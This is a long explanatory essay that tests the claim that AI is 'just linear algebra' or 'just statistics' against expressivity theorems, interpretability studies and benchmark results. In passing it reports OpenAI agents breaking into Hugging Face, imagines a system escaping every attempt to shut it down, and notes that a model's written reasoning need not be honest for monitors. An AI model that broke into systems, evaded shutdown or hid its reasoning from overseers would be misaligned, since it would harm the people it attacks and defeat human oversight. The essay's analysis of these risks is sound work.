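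"Linear algebra" describes an AI system near the bottom of this scale. Whether the system can find a flaw in a bank's software is a question about the top level, which describes the outputs it gives for each input. Facts about the machinery can still limit what a system does. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024), which applies the computational level to neural networks, warns that a researcher might credit a model with a capacity that its architecture cannot compute. But showing that such a limit exists requires an argument about the particular architecture and capacity, and "it is just linear algebra" doesn't include one.

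The philosopher Daniel Dennett called the habit of skipping levels "greedy reductionism" in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). He accepted explaining a thing by its parts, but objected when people rushed to the lowest level and left out the ones in between. His main example was the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who hoped to explain behaviour by a history of rewards without mentioning beliefs or plans.

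*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) imagines one language model that answers questions about baseball and another that gives baking advice. Both predict the next token by multiplying matrices, but that description doesn't explain why only the first can list the pitchers who threw no-hitters in the 1970s, or why it is no help with whisking eggs. Similarly, a trained model whose weights were randomly shuffled would produce gibberish, even though it would perform exactly as many multiplications and additions as before. A list of a model's operations therefore leaves out whatever separates a useful model from a useless one.

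Grzankowski, Downes and Forber also argue that a reduction should stop at what designers have optimised a thing to do. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but the manufacturer added colours and moulds and turned it into a toy. People use WD-40 to loosen rusty parts, but its makers developed it to displace water and have hardly changed the formula since, so on this account it is still just a water displacer. Language models resemble Play-Doh because, after training them to predict the next token, developers train them further to answer questions and give advice. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber think that if everyone were convinced that AI systems were only next-token predictors, it would be hard to see why those systems might pose an existential threat.

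That concedes too much to the slogan, because a system's official function doesn't limit what it can do. A system that was "really" only a next-token predictor could still output the commands for breaking into a hospital's network, and the software around it would execute them.

### Why "linear" is the wrong word

The slogan is also inaccurate as mathematics. A function is linear if doubling the input doubles the output, and if the output for the sum of two inputs is the sum of their separate outputs. Multiplying a vector x by a matrix A is linear. Multiplying the result by a second matrix B gives nothing new, because

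B(Ax) = (BA)x

and BA is itself just one matrix. Suppose A turns the inputs x₁ and x₂ into x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and B adds those two numbers together. The result is 2x₁, which a single layer could have calculated directly. A network of a hundred purely linear layers would collapse into one in the same way, and the other ninety-nine would be wasted.

One layer cannot do much. For example, it cannot compute exclusive-or, the rule that gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a weighted sum, y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, where b is a constant, could compute it. The input (0, 0) must give 0, so b must be 0. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) must each give 1, so w₁ and w₂ must both be 1. But then (1, 1) gives 2, when it should give 0.

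Two units that set negative numbers to zero solve the problem:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The second unit stays at zero until both inputs are on, and then cancels the first. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that some simple networks without trained intermediate layers could not compute certain functions, and many researchers lost interest in neural networks for years. The theorems were correct but did not apply to networks with more layers and nonlinear steps between them, which researchers later learned to train.

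Transformers contain several nonlinear steps. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) gives the formulas for each layer. The part that works on each token separately uses the same max(0, …) function as the exclusive-or network. Attention is nonlinear even before the scores become percentages, because each score multiplies a query by a key and both depend on the input. Doubling the input vectors therefore makes each score four times as large. Attention in effect builds a new matrix for every text, which mixes the tokens in proportions that depend on the text.

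This correction doesn't defeat the linear-algebra argument. Anyone who uses the argument can replace "linear algebra" with "arithmetic", since setting negative numbers to zero is no more dangerous than multiplying them. But exclusive-or is a small example of why the second premise needs support. The two units compute it together although neither does alone, so a person who inspected the operations one at a time would not find the ability in any of them.

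### What a network can represent and what training finds

In 1989 George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik and two colleagues proved the first widely cited universal approximation theorems. They showed, roughly, that a network with a single nonlinear layer can match any continuous function over a limited range of inputs as closely as desired, if the layer has enough units.

The exclusive-or network already contains the idea. As x₁ + x₂ goes from 0 to 1 to 2, its output goes from 0 to 1 to 0, which on a graph is a triangular bump. For a single input x, a third unit makes the line stay flat after the bump:

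max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − 1) + max(0, x − 2)

At x = 1 this gives 1, at x = 2 it gives 2 − 2 = 0, and at x = 3 it gives 3 − 4 + 1 = 0. Many narrow bumps of different heights, added side by side, can approximate any continuous curve, much as a row of thin bars can follow the outline of a hill.

If a dangerous skill amounts to a continuous function from inputs to outputs, being made of arithmetic does not prevent a network from having it. But the theorems don't prove that a large enough network will be able to do anything, although people who fear AI sometimes read them that way. They prove that suitable weights exist for a network of some size, which may be absurdly large. Covering one input with ten bumps takes about 30 units, but a grid with ten positions for each of 100 inputs has 10¹⁰⁰ cells, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The theorems also don't cover inputs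 outside the chosen range, and they apply only when the inputs determine the answer. No network can calculate next week's lottery numbers from last week's, because there is no such function to approximate.

Above all, the theorems leave open whether training will find the right weights. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared seven mathematical theories of what transformers can do with what small transformers and large language models actually did. One task was parity, which extends exclusive-or to a long string by asking whether the number of 1s is odd. Small transformers could not learn even their training examples for this task. Altabaa and colleagues attribute this to training getting stuck, rather than to the limits on what a transformer can express that several of the theories invoke.

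Across the theories, predictions that a task would be hard were right much more often than predictions that it would be easy. Researchers usually support an "easy" prediction by constructing weights by hand that gradient descent may never find. Some "hard" predictions also failed. For example, theories in which each token can attend to only one other token imply that a transformer cannot tell whether a string contains more 1s than 0s. Real transformers average over many tokens, and those that Altabaa and colleagues trained learned the task and could do it on strings longer than any in their training data. Proofs about simplified transformers can therefore underestimate or overestimate what real ones learn.

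### Limits that mathematicians have proved

The best-established mathematical limits on language models come from their fixed number of layers. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) compared one pass through a transformer with a threshold circuit, a network of simple gates that each count how many of their inputs are on and compare the count with a fixed number. They showed that if the precision of the transformer's stored numbers grows only slowly with the length of the text, a circuit with a fixed number of layers can reproduce anything the transformer computes in one pass. The problems that such circuits can solve form a class called TC⁰.

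The limit is on work that has to happen in sequence. A transformer processes all the tokens of its input at the same time, which makes training on thousands of chips practical, but it has no more layers for a long text than for a short one. Merrill and Sabharwal call this the parallelism tradeoff. The tasks they place out of reach in a single pass include finding an exact solution to an arbitrary system of linear equations, which is a standard exercise in a first linear algebra course.

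That result depends on the unproved conjecture that L ≠ P, meaning that some problems a computer can solve in a reasonable time need more than a tiny amount of working memory. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that nobody has even ruled out that TC⁰ contains every problem a computer can solve in a reasonable time. The result also concerns exact answers on sufficiently long inputs, so a transformer may handle short ones easily.

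*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) calculates how large a problem transformers of different depths can handle. With suitable weights, a 32-layer transformer could decide whether a route exists between two points in a network of up to 128 points, and an 80-layer one could do so for up to 2.1 billion. For following a process that is always in one of a fixed number of states, the figures are 107 steps and about 440,000. By this reckoning, two more layers double the size of the route problem a model can handle, and four more double the length of the process. This is because a transformer can combine neighbouring pieces in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on, so each round covers twice as much. These figures assume the best possible weights, which training may not find.

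The limit largely disappears when a model writes out intermediate steps (a chain of thought). Each token it writes becomes part of the input to the next pass, so writing a thousand tokens gives it a thousand passes in a row. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this adds. If the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the model gains little or nothing. If it grows in proportion to the length, a transformer can follow any process with a fixed number of states, however long. If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, which covers most of what people regard as practical computation. Their constructions assume small changes to the standard design, and they warn that running a large model for so many passes would probably take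 too much computation to be practical.

Proofs of this type show how a transformer could imitate a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a long tape. The transformer has no tape, so it records the machine's steps in its own text. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, it adds up the machine's past movements to find its current position on the tape, looks for the last time the machine was there, and reads what the machine wrote. With no limit on the number of steps, a transformer can imitate any Turing machine, and therefore any computer program.

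He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, tested whether models actually rely on the steps they write down. One of their tasks resembles a fairground game in which someone repeatedly rearranges five cups and the player has to give the final order. Here 60 orders are possible, so a guess is right about 1.7% of the time. Small transformers that wrote down the order after every move solved sequences of every length tested, up to 128 moves. When the researchers erased the written steps before the model answered, accuracy fell to the level of guessing. Models trained without written steps handled short sequences but failed on long ones.

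They then tested larger, publicly available models on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH-500 and AIME. Erasing the working lowered accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling its sentences did not lower accuracy, apparently because the models could still read the answer, but shuffling its individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing everything. Nobody knows how well a single pass could do on these problems in theory, so these results are consistent with the theorems but don't test them precisely.

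This limit matters for safety because a model that needs a long sequence of dependent steps to plan something has to write most of them down, where people can monitor them. But as He and colleagues point out, their theorems don't require the written steps to be honest or readable by humans.

Tools further extend what a model can do. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) gives the example of GeneGPT, a language model with access to public genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a set of genomics questions, while models without tools scored between 0 and 0.44. The paper accepts that language models are next-token predictors at the level of mechanism. It recommends that anyone making a claim about them specify the whole system, including its tools, because the model's limits need not apply to the whole system.

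None of these theorems rules out a catastrophe. They concern exact answers to precisely defined problems, and nobody has shown that persuading an official or breaking into a power station requires solving a problem outside P. People also have computational limits, yet they built weapons that could destroy civilisation. A mathematical limit would protect humanity only if it kept AI from becoming capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

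### A verdict that evidence cannot change

The linear-algebra argument applies equally to every neural network, whatever the network can do. A small network that reads handwritten digits takes in the brightness of 784 pixels, passes these numbers through 100 intermediate units and produces a score for each of the ten digits. This is all arithmetic, so by the argument the network cannot endanger civilisation, and everyone agrees that it can't. But if a future system that ran companies, designed viruses and had escaped every attempt to shut it down were a neural network, it would be arithmetic too, and by the same argument it could not endanger civilisation either.

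No test result could change the conclusion of the linear-algebra argument, because the argument doesn't depend on what a system does. Millière and Buckner complain that such claims escape "empirical disconfirmation", and they trace the problem to a habit of treating questions about neural networks as purely theoretical. Heidy Khlaaf's demand that claims about AI extinction be falsifiable therefore applies to the linear-algebra argument too. OpenAI's agents were arithmetic both before and after they broke into Hugging Face, so someone who found the argument convincing in June 2026 had no reason to find it less convincing in August.

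Sceptics can instead argue from evidence. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) describe one way to do this, the robustness strategy, in *Deflating Deflationism*. A student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but only guesses on everyone else's has probably memorised answers. Similarly, a language model that has an ability should succeed on every type of task for which that ability is enough, so failure on some of them makes it less likely that the model has the ability.

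Such arguments need care, because a failure can have another cause. Language models were notorious for miscounting the letter "r" in "strawberry". A tokenizer may split the word into "str", "aw" and "berry", so the model never receives the individual letters. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, two of whom work at Google, compare this to a problem of perception rather than reasoning. Experiments can settle the dispute, for example by giving the model the letters separately.

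### Who has to prove what

The best defence of the slogan is that it is meant only to shift the burden of proof, not to prove that AI is safe. Computers have run an enormous number of programs, and none has ended civilisation, so anyone who says that the next one might has to explain what makes it different. One of Romero's readers argued that if there is something "more" to a model than matrix operations, it should be possible to specify it in technical terms. Romero answered by asking him to do the same for how intelligence emerges from chemistry. The reader was not persuaded that the two cases are comparable.

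He was right to ask for specifics, and an unusual claim does need evidence. But people who fear AI believe that arithmetic with certain weights can plan, persuade and break into computers, and they can support this by measuring how well particular systems do those things. They don't have to believe in an extra ingredient or find one that explains the results, just as we can count a chess program's wins without finding a part of it that wants to win.

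The long record of harmless programs, such as calculators and payroll software, is a reason to trust the next payroll program, but a much poorer reason to trust a system that writes and runs its own software. Nearly all of those earlier programs could do only what their programmers had worked out in advance, and none could outperform people across most intellectual work.

A burden of proof also has to be one that somebody could meet. Suppose a sceptic starts with a probability of one in a million that a given AI system could cause a catastrophe, and then sees evidence that is a thousand times more likely if the system is dangerous than if it isn't. The probability should rise to about one in a thousand. Millière and Buckner likewise start from the deflationary hypothesis that a language model merely looks up answers in a huge memory, then ask whether the evidence refutes it. Someone who responds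 to each new finding by repeating that the system is only linear algebra is claiming a limit on what it can do, rather than setting a burden of proof that evidence could meet.

Romero's reader made a better argument, based on a test. He asked Mistral-Nemo, a language model with 12 billion weights, to act as a novelist and continue the words "It is a truth universally acknowledged". With the randomness turned off, it finished the opening sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* and then gave a dull summary of the plot. With more randomness, it produced variations on the same novel, then abruptly switched to gibberish in several languages. He concluded that such models are useful but a dead end on the way to human-level AI. One small model and one famous sentence cannot support so broad a conclusion, but the test did provide evidence, since a more inventive continuation would have counted against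 him.

Who should carry the burden of proof depends partly on who would be harmed by a mistake. In a criminal court, the prosecution must prove guilt because a wrong conviction harms the accused. Drug manufacturers must show regulators that a new medicine is safe because patients would suffer if it weren't. Companies that try to build superintelligence expose everyone to the result, which is a reason to treat them more like drug manufacturers. A government ban on the technology would also have downsides for other people, so those who want one owe them an argument that it is worth those downsides.

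Refuting the linear-algebra argument does not show that AI is dangerous. Most arithmetic is harmless, and the comparison with brains shows that simple parts can produce great abilities, but not that a transformer's parts do. The good reasons to think the digit reader is safe have nothing to do with matrices. It receives only small images, has learned only to tell ten shapes apart, and outputs ten numbers that someone else has to act on. An agent's developers can list the inputs it receives and the tools it can use, but not what it has learned, because nobody wrote that down.

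## Whether trained networks hold more than surface statistics

Researchers can find out what a network has learned by examining the numbers inside it while it runs, or by giving it problems whose answers it could not have memorised. Both methods can test the claim that AI is "just statistics" in the sense that a model only recombines its training data. If true, that claim would limit what AI can do, unlike most of what people mean by the slogan.

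*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes surface statistics as a long list of correlations that don't reflect the process behind the data. Suppose a network has trained on half of all the sums of two two-digit numbers. If it has only stored those sums, it can only guess at the other half, but if it has found a procedure for adding, it will get nearly all of them right. Its answers to the familiar sums would be the same either way, so the only ways to tell are to try new sums or look inside the network.

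### A board that nobody described

Li and colleagues trained a small eight-layer transformer to predict a legal next move in Othello, using 20 million games made up of random legal moves. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs change colour. The network received each game only as a list of the squares played, with an arbitrary number for each square. The input did not include the rules or any information about which squares were next to each other.

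After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check whether it had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that opened on one particular square, which removed a quarter of all possible games. This copy's error rate on games it had never seen was still only 0.02%.

They then looked for a representation of the board inside the network by training a much smaller network, called a probe, to classify each square as empty, black or white from the first network's internal numbers. The best probe misclassified about 1.7% of the squares. The same type of probe misclassified about 26% when it read a network with random weights, so most of the best probe's success came from what the Othello network had learned.

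To test whether the network used its internal board to predict moves, Li and colleagues changed the internal numbers until the probe reported a different state for one square, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 such changes, the predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for the original predictions. They repeated the test with 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach and found an average of 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59. The network can't have copied its moves for those positions from the training games, because the games never contain them.

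Later work strengthened the finding. The original probe had to be nonlinear, since a weighted sum misread at least 20% of squares. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) studied the same network and found that a weighted sum is enough if researchers label each disc as the current player's or the opponent's instead of as black or white. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board.

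Vafa, Chang and colleagues found in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) that the learned board can be incomplete. When they trained an Othello network further to output the whole board, it often placed discs wrongly, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same moves as the real one. The network seems to have kept as much of the board as it needed to predict legal moves.

Vafa and colleagues also tested whether that knowledge carried over to new tasks, with mixed results. A transformer already trained on Othello moves learned to judge which colour had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights. But on small artificial tasks, the earlier training made the transformer no better at giving the same answer for different move sequences that lead to the same board. It scored 0.70 with the training and 0.71 without, where 1 is perfect.

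Othello is also a small domain with exact rules. The experiments refute the claim that predicting the next token can never produce a model of anything, but they don't settle whether LeCun is right that language models do not understand the physical world.

### Addition by rotation

Researchers have worked out the whole method that a network learned for one simple task. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. Their task used 113 hours instead of 12, and they gave the networks each number as an arbitrary symbol.

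The network learned to treat numbers as rotations. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is a turn of 270° and 5 is a turn of 150°. Together they make 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, and 60° is two o'clock. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, and it combines two angles x and y using identities that many people learn at school:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

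For 270° and 150°, these give 0.5 and 0.866, the cosine and sine of 60°. The real network does this with several speeds of rotation at once. Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account by removing parts of the calculation and measuring the effect on the network's answers.

The network first memorised the sums in its training set and failed on others. After much more training on the same sums, it began to answer new ones correctly, a change that researchers call grokking. The improvement looked sudden from outside, but the rotation method had been developing gradually while the network still relied on memorised answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that the memorised answers interfered with the general method until further training removed them.

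A very different type of network can find the same solution. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) trained a diffusion model, the kind of network that generates pictures, to do modular addition with images, and found that it used the same trigonometric identities. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that different training settings can produce qualitatively different mechanisms for the same task.

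### Inside a commercial language model

A model trained on a large part of the internet is much harder to analyze. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that their employer, Anthropic, released in 2024. They built an approximate copy of it from 30 million "features", patterns of activity that often correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas or a rhyme. They traced how the features influenced one another in the copy, then tested their conclusions by strengthening or suppressing the same features in the original.

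Lindsey and colleagues tested a model on the capital of the state containing Dallas. It correctly answered "Austin", which it might have memorised from a similar sentence. They found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using an intermediate step and a memorised association at the same time.

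Another test gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model wrote a rhyming second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, rather than only when it reached the rhyme. Suppressing "rabbit" changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. In a random sample of 25 poems, Lindsey and colleagues inserted features for a chosen word at the line break, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time.

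TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* presented this result as evidence against the view that language models are merely sophisticated autocomplete. The result does show that a model trained to predict one token at a time can prepare for a token several words ahead. But the plan covered a single line of verse, and Lindsey and colleagues found planning features in only about half of the poems they examined. They could not tell whether the model had failed to plan in the others or their method had missed the planning.

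The model's method of adding 36 and 59 gives some support to the view that models only recombine. One set of features estimated that the answer was near 92. Another had in effect memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, its answer described the usual school method of carrying the 1, which it had probably learned from people's written explanations.

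But the memorised piece was an operation, not a piece of text. The same feature was active when the model predicted the end time of an astronomical measurement, and when it worked out the year of an academic citation from a journal's volume number. The journal was founded in 1960, so the model had to add the volume number, 36, to 1959 to get 1995. If a model can recombine operations like this one and apply them to material that looks completely different, "recombination" doesn't imply that it can only repeat what people have written.

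Concepts also carried over between languages. The model used many of the same features to find the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. When the researchers inserted features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym instead of an opposite in all three languages. A list of which words tend to follow others would not transfer like this, because the three languages use different words.

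Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Even in those cases, they say they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Their experiments show that a mechanism exists, but not how often the model relies on it.

In July 2026 Anthropic published a broader study, Gurnee and colleagues' *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It introduces the "J-lens", a tool for finding concepts that a model is ready to mention, even if it never does. For each word in the vocabulary, it finds the pattern of internal activity that, on average across 1,000 texts, makes the model more likely to produce that word later.

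Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about an old painting while silently working out 3² − 2. The model wrote only the sentence, but the J-lens showed "nine" partway through the layers and "seven" further on. The model could have memorised such an easy calculation, but a memorised answer would not need the intermediate nine.

They could also change the model's answers. When they prompted it to think of a sport and name it, the J-lens showed "soccer" just before the answer. When they replaced the soccer pattern with the rugby pattern, the model answered rugby. To test whether these patterns had a special role, they split the model's representations of various concepts into the part visible to the J-lens, about 6–7% of the variation, and the rest. Swapping the visible part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with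 5% for swapping the much larger remainder.

Part of this is unsurprising, because Gurnee and colleagues designed the tool to find patterns that affect what the model says. The silent arithmetic is more informative, since neither number appeared in the output. The J-lens mostly detects concepts that correspond to a single token, so it misses others, and its inventors call it approximate. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduced a small example on an open model, a first step towards independent confirmation. None of this requires the model to be conscious, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether it is.

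### Orbits without gravity

A network can predict accurately without having found the real explanation. Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of planets from the shapes of their orbits, but only Isaac Newton's law of gravity explained those shapes and applied to new problems. Vafa and colleagues tested whether a transformer that learned to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law. They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict the planets' positions almost perfectly, even in systems that were not in its training data.

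They then trained the network a little further to output the gravitational force on each planet. Newton's law makes this force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. The network's predictions were poor. Vafa and colleagues used a program to search for the formula that best fitted the network's predictions, and got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One formula was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't involve distance. When they applied the same procedure to a simple program that had the true masses and positions, they recovered Newton's law every time.

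They also ran a small test on three commercial models of the time: OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received the path of a planet with 10 of its 450 force values and had to fill in the rest. Most of the results were poor, although Newton's law almost certainly appeared many times in the models' training data. The prompt didn't label the numbers as forces, so the models had to recognise the law in unfamiliar data, which is a fair test of understanding but a harder one than a physics exam.

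*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the orbit network failed because of how Vafa and colleagues had set it up. They had cut each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own random vector, so the network began training with no information about which intervals were neighbours. It never learned an accurate map of space, which it needed to calculate distances. Liu and colleagues gave their network ordinary coordinates and added small random errors during training to make it more robust. This network predicted orbits well but still did not represent forces accurately.

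In the end, the outcome depended on how much of the past the network could use. Without gravity, a planet would keep moving in a straight line at a constant speed, so one that went from position 3 to position 5 in one step would reach 7 in the next. Gravity causes the difference between 7 and the planet's actual position. Two positions are therefore enough to predict the next one, but only if the network can work out the gravitational force.

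Liu and colleagues probed their networks for what they had learned, scoring the fit so that 1 is perfect. For a network that could use only the planet's last two positions, the score was 0.999 for the gravitational force. For one that could use 100 positions, the scores were about 0.9 for the force and 0.998 for the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit. The first network had learned something like Newton's theory, and the second something like Kepler's. The second made more accurate long-range predictions.

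This reply weakens the claim that transformers cannot learn physical laws. But the researchers chose the two-position limit because they already knew the law, and a probe can find only a quantity that someone thinks to look for. A network might also represent the force without using it correctly in a new task, which is what Vafa and colleagues had tested. Their warning against inferring understanding from accurate predictions therefore still applies.

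Even so, the network that failed to learn the law of gravity predicted orbits in new solar systems, so it was doing more than repeating its training data. Much useful knowledge lies between surface statistics and the true laws of nature. Sailors, for example, navigated by the stars for centuries without a correct theory of what stars were.

### Puzzles with too many moves

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published the best-known recent evidence against reasoning in language models, *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They tested models that write out long working before they answer, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on four puzzles that could be made gradually harder. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least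 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 3 disks need 7 moves, 8 need 255 and 10 need 1,023.

Ordinary language models matched or beat the reasoning models on easy puzzles but did worse on harder ones. Both types failed completely once the puzzles passed a certain size. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write less working, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them an explicit algorithm for the puzzle did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed a general ability to solve problems of this type.

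Critics blamed the tests. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that some starting positions in another of the puzzles, River Crossing, were impossible to solve. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objects that writing out every move tests a model's ability to sustain a long output more than its reasoning. It reports that models were very accurate when asked instead for a short program that prints the 32,767-move solution for 15 disks. These tests were preliminary, and the models may have remembered the program, which is a standard exercise in programming courses.

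Limits on length can explain only some of the failures. The models could write up to 64,000 tokens. If each move takes about ten tokens, a complete list of moves for 13 disks would not fit, but a list for eight disks would take only about 2,550 tokens. The models' accuracy fell sharply beyond about eight disks.

An accumulation of small errors may explain more. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, and any mistake ruins the solution, it will solve 77% of puzzles with 255 moves but only 36% of those with 1,023. Its success rate would fall steeply even though it used the right method throughout. This cannot be the whole explanation, though, because models that made more than 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi could still fail at shorter puzzles that required harder choices.

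The experiment is therefore better evidence about reliability than about surface statistics. In theory, a model that writes out its steps can follow the algorithm for any number of disks, and an ordinary program a few lines long does so without mistakes. The models that Apple tested, from late 2024 and early 2025, could not do this, even when given instructions. Newer models may manage more disks, but they could still have a correct method and fail to carry it out.

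### Problems that models could not have memorised

If models could only return answers from their training data, they would do badly on new problems no matter how large they became. Two benchmarks are designed to contain such problems, and scores on both rose from near zero to very high levels.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, an organisation that measures AI progress. Each has a definite answer that a computer can check, and Epoch keeps nearly all the problems private. Epoch launched the set with 50 problems in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. It later solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared that the set could no longer distinguish between the best models.

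The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch released a corrected version with 43 Tier 4 problems, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Some of the low scores in 2025 may therefore have come from faulty questions. But even if 42% of the original 50 problems were faulty and the best model of 2025 would have solved all of them once corrected, its score would still have been below 50%, so most of the rise must have another cause. A more serious doubt is that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has had access to many of the problems, so the test is less able to rule out memorisation by OpenAI's own models.

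ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, consists of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all the games, but the best score by a leading model at launch was 0.5%. According to the foundation, Claude Opus 5 reached about 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September.

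On the same day, GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% on the same benchmark. The gap between the two scores doesn't measure progress in the model, because it came from the harness, the software that passes each game to the model, returns its moves and manages the record of the game so far. The lower score used a standard harness that treats every company's models alike, which the foundation uses for comparisons. The higher score used a harness with features that OpenAI had designed for managing long records. The standard score is fairer for comparing models, but the higher one is a better guide to what the model can do with software built for it.

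These scores are hard to reconcile with the idea that models can only return what people have already written. They also bear on Gopnik, Yiu and Kosoy's argument that language models are poorly suited to working out the structure of an unfamiliar world. ARC-AGI-3 requires this, although its worlds are much simpler than a child's. Companies can train their models on similar games once they know the format, which may explain some of the rise. But practice that helps a model with new games teaches it a skill, not just a set of answers.

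High scores are weaker evidence about real work, because both benchmarks set self-contained tasks with clear measures of success. An engineer or a doctor often has to decide what the problem is and may not learn for months whether the solution worked. A success rate of 97.6% is excellent for a mathematician who can check each answer and discard the wrong ones, but would be unacceptable in a system that dispensed drugs without supervision. On longer tasks, OpenAI's agents still often needed human help in September 2026. But unreliability gives little protection against break-ins and other attempts that a system can easily repeat.

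### What the word "statistics" describes

People who call language models statistical are right about how developers make them, because fitting weights to data is a standard statistical method. But it doesn't follow that the trained model can contain only a summary of which words or numbers tend to occur together.

The modular-addition network shows why this doesn't follow. Nanda and colleagues trained it on the same sums with the same method throughout. Early in training it had memorised answers, and later it had a procedure that worked for sums that were not in its training data. "It is just statistics" was equally true of the network at both times, so nobody could have used the phrase to predict whether it would get a new sum right.

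## Whether a system needs wants to act against people

A network that has learned a general procedure might still never use it against anyone. Many sceptics expect that it won't, because it has no desires. The mathematician Timothy Gowers used to rely on this argument. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) recalls that it was his main objection in a recorded conversation about extinction with Eliezer Yudkowsky in January 2025. He argued that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us all, and that it was not clear that it had any.

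The recording never appeared. Gowers thinks this was probably because he took the risk much less seriously than Yudkowsky and had offered only "level-1 arguments". In his view of any big debate, level 1 consists of the arguments that occur to people when they first think about the subject, level 2 of the common replies, and level 3 of the replies to those. He finds it disheartening when people who deny climate change repeat a level-1 argument whose answer takes two seconds to find. By October 2026 he had concluded that his own arguments about AI were of the same type.

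Gowers changed his mind after Jacob Tsimerman invited him to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. He accepted because he did not know how worried he ought to be. He had avoided the subject partly because he feared it would force him to act. He then learned some disturbing details of the break-in at Hugging Face, and read Soares and Yudkowsky's book within 24 hours. He remains very uncertain and doesn't try to persuade readers of any particular level of risk. He asks only that people who dismiss the danger for a bottom-layer reason find an answer to the standard reply.

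The standard reply to this argument depends on separating two meanings of "want", and the argument could still be right if that reply is bad.

### Feeling a desire and steering towards a result

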